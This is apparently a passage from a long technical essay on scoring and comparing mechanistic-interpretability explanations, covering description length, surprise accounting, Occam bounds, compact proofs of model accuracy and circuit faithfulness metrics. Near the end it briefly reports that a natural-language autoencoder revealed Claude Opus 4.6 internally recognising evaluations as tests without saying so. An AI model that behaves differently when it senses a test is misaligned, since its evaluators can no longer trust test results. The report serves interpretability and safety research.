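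One experiment compared autoencoders that were trained on images of handwritten digits and had equal reconstruction error. The sparsest learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the least sparse learned dots and fragments. An autoencoder of intermediate sparsity gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This result is encouraging for preferring simpler explanations, but it comes from one small dataset on which people already had a good idea of what the parts should be.

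Description length can also limit *feature splitting*, where an autoencoder uses several narrow features in place of a few general ones. Suppose properties A and B are each present 10% of the time. An autoencoder can have a feature for each, or it can have three: "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average. Its description length, which one gets by adding up the entropy of each feature, depends on how often A and B occur together:

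| How often both are present | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (A and B independent) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 9% of the time | 0.94 bits | 0.60 bits |

Under a description-length criterion, a separate feature for "both A and B" is worth adding only if the combination is common. But how common it is depends on the data, and the network may handle A and B separately even when they nearly always occur together. A penalty on description length might not have stopped Olah's transcoder from memorising an input that made up 5% of its data.

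The same kind of accounting can compare designs. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a study of networks that process images, features come in blocks that switch on together, so the message only needs to identify the active blocks. If 4,000 features are grouped into 1,000 blocks of four, identifying five active blocks takes 43 bits, compared with 178 bits to identify 20 active features individually. The paper found the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four features.

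A short description can still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously more enlightening. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require *independent additivity*, which means that people can understand each feature separately and that the explanation of several features together is the sum of their separate explanations.

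### Paying for errors

The autoencoders in the digit experiment all had the same reconstruction error, so the shortest description was the obvious choice, but competing explanations of a model often have different error rates. A *two-part code* puts errors and length on the same scale. The first part states the explanation, and the second lists the outputs it gets wrong, so the two parts together are enough to reconstruct the model's outputs exactly.

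For yes-or-no outputs, it's enough to list where the errors are, since a wrong "yes" must be a "no". If an explanation takes L bits and makes k errors on n outputs, the total is

L + log₂(n + 1) + log₂ C(n, k).

The middle term is the description length needed to specify the number of errors, which can be any number from 0 to n. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs out of n, and its logarithm is the description length needed to specify which outputs are wrong.

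A 40-bit explanation might be wrong on 2% of outputs, and a 150-bit one on 0.2%. On 1,000 outputs, the shorter explanation would then make 20 errors and the longer one 2. On 200 outputs, the shorter one might make 4 errors and the longer one none.

| | 40 bits, 1,000 outputs | 150 bits, 1,000 outputs | 40 bits, 200 outputs | 150 bits, 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 40 | 150 | 40 | 150 |
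| Number of errors | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Which outputs are wrong | 138.0 | 18.9 | 25.9 | 0 |
| Total, rounded | 188 | 179 | 74 | 158 |

For example, C(1000, 2) = 1000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500, and log₂ 499,500 ≈ 18.9. C(1000, 20) is about 3.4 × 10⁴¹, and its base-2 logarithm is about 138.0.

The longer explanation takes 110 more bits to state. Its greater accuracy saves only 26 bits on 200 outputs, so the shorter explanation is preferable until there are enough outputs to make up the difference. At these error rates, that takes a little over 900 outputs, and on 1,000 the longer explanation saves 119 bits. A researcher with little data should therefore prefer the shorter, rougher explanation, but may have good reason to switch to the longer one after collecting more.

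I trust the 84-bit margin more than the 9-bit one. A different language could easily make one of the explanations 10 bits shorter, which would flip the ranking on 1,000 outputs.

"Errors" here means disagreements with the *model*, not wrong answers to the task.

The data can also include activations. Explanations A and B of the XOR network tie on outputs alone, but including the values of neurons 1 and 2 on the four inputs adds eight items. A gets all eight right, and B gets four wrong. Stating the number of errors takes the same number of bits for both explanations, but B needs another log₂ C(8, 4) = log₂ 70 ≈ 6.1 bits to specify which four items are wrong. The two-part code can therefore favor an explanation that matches the network's intermediate steps, but only if the data include those steps.

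### Hard to vary

The score hv(E) = log P(x_T | E) − k(E) is an explanation's fit to the data minus its complexity, and hard-to-vary explanations are the local maxima of this score. If the logarithm is to base 2 and k is the description length, hv(E) is the negative of the length of a two-part code, which uses k(E) bits to describe the explanation and −log P(x_T | E) bits to encode the data given the explanation. A higher hv therefore means a shorter total message.

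Hardness to vary adds a comparison between an explanation and small edits of it. The 40-bit explanation, for example, makes 20 errors on 1,000 outputs, and one of them could be patched by adding "except on input 37". Naming one input out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and going from 20 errors to 19 saves only 5.6 bits, so the patch increases the total. But if a 10-bit change to the rule removes ten errors at once, it saves 60 bits for the 10 it adds, which means the original explanation was not hard to vary.

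Two rival explanations can both be hard to vary, because the maximum is only local. The requirement rules out explanations with loose or unnecessary details, but choosing between two that meet it means comparing their totals.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a formula for how *ad hoc* an amendment is, based on a test by the philosopher Samuel Schindler. If H is the added hypothesis and B is background knowledge, it is

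P(H) − P(H | E, B).

An amendment is ad hoc if it accounts for some awkward data but the original explanation and background knowledge make it less likely than it would otherwise be. For example, suppose someone explains a bracket model by the nesting rule, and the model then accepts `())(()`. They could add that the model skips the nesting check at the third position in strings of this length. That would account for the answer, but such a gap is unlikely if the model checks nesting at every position.

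### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which Jacob Hilton wrote in 2024, proposes a related score. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation.) The score is again a sum of two parts in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first part counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, which are facts about the network that could easily have been different. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those facts.

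Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It has two halves that receive the same inputs, and a final gate that combines their outputs. The wiring looks random, yet the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
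| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half is matched by an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be true or false, so recording each one takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs gives "true" three quarters of the time, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces this to log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits per output. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes almost as many bits as it saves, although the pattern is half of the full explanation. Together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it implies that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other. One of the two halves therefore always outputs "true", so the final OR does too.

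With a two-part code for the outputs alone, the best explanation would have been "the answer is always true", which is very short and makes no errors but doesn't explain why this particular circuit behaves that way. Surprise accounting suits mechanistic explanations better because the explanation has to be about the circuit's parts. But it still has a version of the language problem. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit if the only options are AND and OR, but four bits if the gate could be any of the 16 functions of two bits.

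The score can also help researchers decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. Hilton built the circuit by choosing one half at random and then adding its exact opposite, so there was no further structure to find. More generally, he compares the total surprise with the amount of selection, in bits, that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

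ARC's *AlgZoo* uses this as a definition of full understanding and applies it to trained networks. One of them has ten weights and picks the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000. The explanation takes 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between combinations of them, and 22 for two near-equalities. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied.

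The definition is clear, but so far almost nothing of practical interest meets it. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. In a network with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers, ARC worked out what several of the neurons compute but couldn't use this to estimate the network's accuracy well.

### What a short explanation guarantees

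These scores reward simplicity, but that doesn't show that simple explanations are more likely to be right. People who defend simplicity often treat two different claims as one. One is that simpler explanations *of a model* better predict its behaviour on new inputs. The other is that *models* generalise because their internal structure is simple.

A well-known result, the Occam bound, supports the claim about explanations. Fix a language in which no complete description is the beginning of another. Suppose an explanation takes L bits in this language and makes no errors on n randomly drawn inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, its true error rate on inputs of the same kind is at most

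(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n.

The proof is short.

1. If an explanation's true error rate is above ε, it gets n random inputs right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn).
2. Allow each explanation of L bits a probability of d × 2^(−L) of passing by luck. In a language of this type, the values of 2^(−L) for all possible explanations add up to at most 1. So the probability that *any* bad explanation passes is at most d.
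3. Set e^(−εn) equal to d × 2^(−L) and solve for ε.

With n = 1,000 and d = 0.05, a 40-bit explanation that makes no errors on the data has a true error rate of at most (27.7 + 3.0) / 1000, or about 3%. For a 150-bit explanation, the limit is (104.0 + 3.0) / 1000, or about 11%. The limit is lower for the shorter explanation because there are far fewer short explanations than long ones, so it is less likely that a bad one would fit all the data by chance.

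The bound holds even if the researcher picked the explanation after seeing the 1,000 outputs, because the second step covers every explanation at once. But it is only an upper limit, so the 150-bit explanation may be perfect even though we have less assurance that it is.

The language must be fixed before anyone sees the outputs. Otherwise, someone could invent a language in which their favourite explanation is a single symbol, one bit long. The formula would then give a limit of 0.4%, although the explanation is no better. The second step of the proof fails in this case because it counts the explanations in a language that doesn't depend on the data.

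The test inputs must also come from the same source as the inputs the explanation will later be applied to, because the first step assumes that a bad explanation is as likely to fail on each test input as on each future one. If the future inputs are of a different kind, an explanation can be wrong on all of them even though it had no chance of failing the test.

For the bracket models, the counting rule is one of the nesting rule's two conditions, so it is shorter in any ordinary language. Both rules fit the training data, and the Occam bound correctly implies that both will do well on more strings of the same kind. But the bound gives no reason to prefer the counting rule on strings where the two disagree, and anyone who preferred it there would have been wrong about every model that checks nesting.

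### Simplified models that diverge from the original

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified versions of a model still match it on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small Transformers to predict the next closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The first layer of a trained model computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses that depth to find the bracket that is still open.

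An attention head decides where to look by comparing two lists of numbers, a *query* for the current position and a *key* for each candidate position. Friedman and colleagues simplified this comparison in the second layer in three ways:

- They kept only the few dimensions along which the queries and keys vary most.
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
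- They left the queries and keys alone but made the head put all its weight on the highest-scoring position.

Researchers often use the first two methods to find out what a head does. Both depend on a sample of training data, whereas the third doesn't.

With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The simplification based on clusters had the same problem. Both simplifications kept coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lost some of the finer detail that the model needs on harder strings.

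Putting all the weight on one position caused the opposite error. The simplified model matched the original on unfamiliar patterns, but on strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original got about 75% right and the simplified model did slightly better. It still fails as an explanation, because someone who relied on it would expect the original to handle deep nesting better than it does.

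Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models, which they trained on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head at a time. The worst case was a head that seems to help copy names from earlier in the program. Simplifying it to 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement with the original model on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in languages the model hadn't seen, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. However, they found no noticeable gap for deeply nested Java, so simplification doesn't always do more harm on unfamiliar inputs.

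This counts against the broader idea that a simple explanation that fits the familiar cases has captured what is essential, though it doesn't contradict the Occam bound, which doesn't cover such inputs. The dimensions that vary most in the training data needn't be the ones that matter on other data. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, as Friedman and colleagues suggest, but rare features could still be lost because they account for so little of the variation.

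Later findings are similar. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Heindrich et al. (2025) and Kantamneni et al. (2025) as evidence that sparse autoencoders often fail to generalise to new settings or tasks.

### Ties that simplicity can't break

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two neurons, P and Q, hold copies of the same bit. The explanations "P alone" and "Q alone" are equally simple by any measure that treats the two neurons alike. A language could break the tie by giving P a shorter name than Q, but the preference would then come from the choice of names rather than from the network.

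Simplicity doesn't have to favour the wrong answer here, though. Suppose the language uses one bit per neuron to state whether it belongs to the circuit. Then "P alone", "Q alone" and "both" each take two bits, and none of them makes an error on the network's ordinary outputs. They differ once we include the eight experiments that set P or Q to 0 or 1 while the input is 0 or 1. "P alone" gets two of these wrong, because it predicts 0 when P is set to 0 and the input is 1, and when Q is set to 1 and the input is 0. Stating which two are wrong takes log₂ C(8, 2) ≈ 4.8 bits. "Q alone" needs the same number of extra bits, and "both" needs none. The two-part code therefore favours "both", and the difference comes entirely from the experiments.

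### When the model itself isn't simple

The other claim, that models generalise because their internal structure is simple, would give researchers a reason to look for short explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of it, arguing that a model can generalise only by picking up regularities in its training data, and that these regularities are what make a shorter description possible. A network that has only memorised random labels has learned no regularities that would allow a shorter description.

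Large networks seem to be a counterexample, because they generalise well despite their enormous number of weights. Friedman and colleagues mention the common reply that training itself favours solutions that are simpler and more compressible than one would expect from the number of weights.

That reply may well be right, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two particular explanations. A rule that is simple for a network to learn may not have a short description in the language researchers use. In the bracket models, for instance, weight decay favoured different rules at different depths, so we can't tell which rule a given model has learned just from the claim that training favours the simple one.

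The claim is also limited to behaviour that generalises, and a lot of behaviour may not generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some models memorise certain answers or fall back on "bags of faulty heuristics". The true explanation of such a model is long and untidy, and a preference for simplicity can lead researchers to choose a neat algorithm that the model doesn't use.

Suppose a model uses 30 rules of thumb that take 20 bits each to state, or 600 bits in total. A 60-bit algorithm matches its outputs 95% of the time. On 1,000 outputs, it takes 282 bits to state which 50 the algorithm gets wrong, for a total of 342, so choosing the shorter two-part code would select the false explanation. On 3,000 outputs with the same error rate, the algorithm's total rises to about 914 bits, and the true explanation has the shorter code. These totals leave out the bits needed to state the number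 of errors, which are the same for both explanations.

More data therefore correct the mistake, but only if they include enough cases where the rules of thumb and the algorithm give different outputs. If those cases are rare in ordinary use, the algorithm may remain the preferred explanation for a long time. A researcher who suspects this should look at the outputs that the algorithm predicts incorrectly. If these cases share a feature, such as a particular word or an unusually large number, that feature is a clue to one of the rules and suggests where to look for more such cases.

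Sometimes the search won't find anything shorter than the full list. ARC's view of lookup tables seems right here too: if a model has memorised facts and no other explanation has a lower total surprise, the table is a good enough explanation.

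## Scoring accuracy and simplicity together with proofs

A two-part code measures both an explanation's length and its errors in bits. *Compact proofs* are another way to weigh accuracy against simplicity. Researchers use an explanation to prove that the model reaches a certain accuracy, then record the proven accuracy and how much computation the proof needed. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reasoned that people who understand a network should be able to prove something about its accuracy without running it on every input.

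### From an explanation to a guarantee

The starting point is a model with weights θ, an explanation E and a distribution of inputs. There are three steps:

1. Write a program V, the *verifier*, which uses E to decide what to calculate from the weights. Its output is a number between 0 and 1.
2. Prove that, whatever weights V receives, its output is never higher than the accuracy of the network with those weights.
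3. Run V on θ. The result, b, is a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy.

The whole proof consists of the argument in step 2 and a record of the run in step 3. The record is usually much longer, so Gross and colleagues use its length as the length of the proof.

Step 2 requires the argument to hold for all weights, including weights that E describes badly, so a false explanation can lead to a low guarantee but not a false one.

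Each proof gets two scores. *Tightness* is b / s, where b is the accuracy the proof guarantees and s is the model's true accuracy. If a model is right 99.9% of the time and the proof guarantees 95.3%, the tightness is about 0.954. *Compactness* measures simplicity by how little computation the proof takes, rather than by description length. Gross and colleagues count the arithmetic operations the verifier performs and work out how fast that count grows with the size of the model and its inputs.

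It's easy to do well on either score alone. The *brute-force proof* runs the model on every input and counts the correct answers. Its bound is exact, but it requires no understanding, and most networks have far too many possible inputs to check. Anyone can prove without computation that a model's accuracy is at least 0%, but this bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it gives almost no information.

Useful proofs lie between these extremes. Each one skips some of the model's calculations and has to assume they had the worst possible effect. If the explanation is right about which calculations matter, the worst case isn't very bad and the bound stays high. A better explanation should therefore give a tighter bound for the same amount of computation, or the same bound for less. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as pushing out the frontier of the best available trade-offs between tightness and computation.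 If one explanation gives a tighter bound but needs more computation, we can't tell from the scores alone which is better.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on 151 small Transformers, trained from different random seeds to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with one attention head, and 8,320 weights. After training on fewer than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, the models were right on 99.92% of all inputs on average.

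According to the explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. The model gives its answer at the last position, so the last number can also influence the output without going through the head. This direct influence is small.

Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. On the input (12, 11, 11, 11), the 12 gets 1 / (1 + 3/3.44), or about 53% of the attention, more than the three 11s combined. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

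Each part of this explanation lets a proof skip some work.

- *The head takes a weighted average of what it copies.* To show that the model is right on (5, 9, 20, 12), it is enough to check simpler inputs such as (5, 5, 20, 12) and (9, 9, 20, 12). Roughly speaking, a mixture of 5s and 9s can't do more harm than the worse of the two. The proof then needs to cover only combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other, of which there are at most 64³, or about 262,000. Since order hardly matters, it can assume the worst order for each combination.
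- *Numbers well below the largest get little attention.* The proof can treat all of them as one group and check only the worst case. If the worst case fails, the whole group counts as wrong. Inputs whose two largest different numbers are too close together also count as wrong, without any check.
- *Attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.* The table of attention scores for every pair of numbers can then be replaced by a much simpler one with a single pattern. In the trained models, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest.

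The table below shows five of the 102 proof strategies, with bounds averaged over the 151 models. "Unexplained values" are the numbers that a proof still has to calculate because the explanation doesn't supply them. For brute force, these are the 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained values |
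|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | Weighted average, order | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | Also groups the smaller numbers | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Low-rank attention | Also uses the single attention pattern | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |
| Quadratic attention | The same, with a cruder check of what is left over | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

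The cubic proof is the most impressive because it guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points below brute force's while needing about four million times fewer operations. Its advantage grows with longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

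The low-rank proof is less successful because it takes at least as much compute as the sub-cubic one. It simplifies only the attention scores, and the verifier still has to calculate the copying part in full. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound that part with little compute, and they suspect this is partly because they don't understand how the weights carry out the copying. "The head copies what it attends to" correctly describes the result but doesn't explain how the network achieves it. A proof step that takes a lot of compute can therefore show where an explanation is incomplete.

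### Why an unfaithful explanation loosens the bound

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a *pessimal* ablation, which replaces whatever an explanation leaves out with the values that would hurt the model's performance most.

Suppose that, according to an explanation, the correct answer beats its closest rival by 5 points on some input. If everything the explanation leaves out can change this margin by at most 2 points, the model is certain to be right. If a less faithful explanation leaves out parts that could change the margin by 6 points, the verifier has to count the input as wrong even if the model gets it right, and each such input lowers the bound.

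The trained models allow a test of this, because the single attention pattern describes some of them better than others. Gross and colleagues compared models under the same type of proof and found tighter bounds where the pattern was more dominant. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. With other input lengths and ranges of numbers, the figure was between 22% and 42%. This is reasonable evidence that the bound measures faithfulness, although other things clearly affect it too.

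When all the proofs are pooled, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more of the explanation have looser bounds. These proofs also skip more of the model's calculations, and nearly every skipped calculation reduces accuracy. A comparison of two explanations should therefore use proofs that require roughly the same amount of computation. Otherwise, a vague explanation whose proof uses a lot of computation can look better than a detailed one whose proof uses little.

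### Small errors in the worst case

The main obstacle to larger proofs is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 small errors unexplained, each of which can shift the margin between the right answer and its rival by 0.1 points in either direction. In the worst case, they all shift it the same way, for a total of 10 points, so a proof can't guarantee the right answer on an input with a margin of 5 points. But if the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, their total is typically about 0.1 × √100, or 1 point, and the model almost certainly gets that input right.

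This problem already appears in the one-layer models, where the table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Replacing that product with its strongest pattern causes only a small error. Simplifying the matrices separately would take less computation, but the proof must then allow for the worst way their errors could combine. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy bound vacuous.

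A better explanation would help if it showed why the errors don't reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short reason, and that the errors are just unstructured noise. In that case, an explanation could be right about everything that matters and still not yield a useful bound.

They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. Errors would be treated as independent unless there was some reason not to, which in the example means working with 1 point instead of 10. ARC, which funded the project, has pursued this idea in its work on heuristic explanations. The result is no longer a proof, however. If the errors turn out to be related on some inputs, the estimate can be too high, and the calculation won't reveal this. That may be acceptable for ranking two explanations, since a fair estimate is more informative than two bounds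 of 0%, but it's harder to accept if someone needs a guarantee that a model is safe.

### Extensions to other networks

The models that find the largest number have no layers of ordinary neurons, though such layers make up much of a typical Transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to one of these layers, in a one-layer network that adds numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had found that the layer doubles the frequency of the waves that encode its inputs. But they had established this by running the layer on every input, which, by the standard of compact proofs, explains nothing about how it works.

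Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. In simplified form, with a and b as the inputs, c as a possible answer and k as a frequency,

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve, and the layer adds up the rectangles. The error of such a sum depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steeply the curve can rise, and a verifier can work out both without trying every pair of inputs. This gave a non-vacuous bound on the layer's error in time proportional to the number of weights. It is a bound on the layer's output, though, and not on the accuracy of the whole network.

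In 2025, another team used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of how networks learn group multiplication.

All these proofs required people to write a new verifier for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a way to automate this. A *crosscoder* is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations in many layers with a single set of features. A general recipe for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model that has one. The recipe limits the gap between the model's activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them, one layer at a time:

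error after a layer ≤ m × (error before it) + new error,

where m is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. The formula shows how quickly a worst-case bound can deteriorate. If m is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10.

The paper tests the idea on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bound is vacuous for the full model but not for individual layers of neurons. Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron, while the low-compute calculation considers only the strongest one. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for just 30% of the combined strength of the features at a neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

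A penalty like this could make an explanation simpler but less faithful, as happened with Olah's transcoder. This is less of a risk with a compact proof, because any mismatch between the explanation and the model's computation adds to the error and loosens the bound.

Researchers have applied the method to a model about 4,000 times the size of the original ones, but they have not obtained a useful bound on the whole model. Gross and colleagues' accuracy guarantees are for one-layer networks that perform a single, simple task.

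*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses existing neural network verification software to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, not just on a sample. It also provides guarantees about patching and how small the circuit is. The method is closer to a direct test of an explanation, since it compares the circuit with the model and not with the correct answers. But the guarantees don't extend to any algorithm that someone assigns to the circuit.

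### What a bound leaves open

A bound covers only the inputs in the stated distribution. For the models that find the largest number, this is every possible input, each with equal probability. The proofs bound the model's performance on separate groups of inputs, so a researcher can easily reweight the groups, but the new bound may be much lower. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves up to 4.7% of inputs uncovered, and the bound would be close to zero for someone who mostly used those. Restricting the distribution to familiar inputs can leave even more uncovered. Even a perfect bound on familiar strings would not have shown how the bracket models of Li and colleagues behave on strings where counting and nesting differ.

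A lower bound on accuracy also doesn't improve when an explanation accounts for a model's mistakes. If a model wrongly answers 5 on the input (6, 5, 5, 5), an explanation that predicts this error gets no higher bound than one that doesn't. Gross and colleagues expect that upper bounds would also be straightforward to prove, and those would be tighter for an explanation that predicts the error. A tight bound doesn't confirm every claim in an explanation, because the verifier may not use them all. An invented step that the verifier never uses doesn't lower the score.

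The most serious problem for choosing between explanations is that a bound may be loose because of the proof rather than the explanation. For the same explanation and about the same amount of computation, the sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% with one mathematical trick and only 34.9% without it.

A small example shows how the trick works. Suppose the margin for the right answer is the sum of two terms, and both depend on a setting y:

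| | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 0 | between 9 and 11 | between 9 and 11 |
| y = 2 | 10 | between −1 and 1 | between 9 and 11 |

The margin is never below 9. A proof that minimizes each term separately gets 0 + (−1) = −1, because it combines the first term at y = 1 with the second term at y = 2, even though both terms must use the same y. Moving the second term's average for each y into the first term fixes this. The first term is then 10 in both rows, the second varies only between −1 and 1, and the separate minima add up to the correct 9.

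An even more extreme case comes from proofs that simplify the direct path from the last number to the output. The simplest version guarantees an accuracy of 0.0003%, and a better way of bounding the leftover error raises the guarantee to 63.3%. Someone who saw only the simplest version might have concluded that the explanation was worthless.

A researcher who wrote one of two competing explanations will probably work harder on its proof than on the other's. A fair comparison would therefore put similar effort into both proofs, or build both verifiers with the same method. If one explanation still gets a looser bound when both verifiers use the same amount of compute, that counts against it, but less than a failed prediction would, because someone may still find a better proof.

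### A score that needs a complete explanation

Compact proofs are demanding because the bound must hold even if every part of the model that the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible. A correct and useful explanation of half of a network may still yield a bound of 0%. The method therefore suits research that aims for complete explanations, and two prominent teams have moved away from that aim.

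Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

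The tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), developed at Anthropic, is valuable even though it doesn't provide a full mechanism. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped reveal cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Such descriptions don't give an algorithm from which a verifier could calculate the model's accuracy, so compact proofs can't rank them. Researchers have to compare them by their predictions or by experiments on the model.

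Complete explanations may still be possible despite the change of priorities. Lindsey's reasons are largely about what safety work needs now, and some researchers have become more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If that is right, it removes one obstacle to compact proofs, but errors would still accumulate. Accumulated errors made bounds vacuous even in a one-layer network whose attention pattern Gross and colleagues understood well.

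For now, compact proofs are most useful for comparing explanations of small networks or of single layers in larger ones. At that scale, explanations can be complete enough to give a bound well above zero, and there are few enough steps that the worst case stays close to the model's actual behavior.

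## Telling a real difference from noise and chance

Most comparisons of explanations rely on measured scores, not proofs, and a higher score may not mean a better explanation. If one circuit recovers 87% of a model's performance and a rival recovers 82%, the gap may come from how the researchers ablated the rest of the model, how they averaged the results, which inputs they happened to draw, or how many circuits they tried before settling on one.

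### One circuit, many scores

The standard example is the GPT-2 circuit that picks "Mary" in the sentence about John and Mary. Its discoverers ablated everything outside the circuit and calculated

score = 100% × (circuit's margin) / (full model's margin),

where the margin is how much higher the network scores "Mary" than "John". The circuit got 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit again with small changes to the method.

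The discoverers had replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that name three different people. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole parts, the scores rose substantially. When they used the activation from a single other sentence instead of an average, the scores fell. The scores also depended on whether the ablation distinguished between word positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave "John" the higher probability. The version closest to what the discoverers had claimed, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. A faithful circuit should match the model, so that score isn't better than 87%.

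Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They argue that the scores are unstable because the ablation partly determines the task. They show this with a small Transformer whose weights come from a known program, so the correct circuit isn't in doubt. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the connection's activation with the one from another input changes nothing, and the circuit can leave it out. Each circuit is correct for the task that its ablation helps determine.

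Researchers therefore have to choose the ablation that fits their claim. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for a circuit that should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation for one that only has to pick the right name. Some later papers check more than one option. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages. The tests also differ in difficulty. In early results for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), even one condition of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. If one explanation scores 90% on one test and another scores 80% on a different test, we can't tell from those scores which explanation is better.

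### Outliers and unstable circuits

The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing its margin by the model's. In an invented example with two prompts, the model's margins are 4.0 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5. The circuit is off by 0.4 on both prompts, but it scores 90% on the first and 500% on the second. Averaging the margins first gives 2.05 / 2.05, or 100%, while averaging the percentages gives 295%.

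Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and worried that the circuit matched the model only on average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, find that these extreme scores are mostly harmless. They usually came from prompts where the model's own effect was close to zero, so the formula divided by a tiny number. The plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This is a good reason to compare explanations by plain differences, or to average before dividing.

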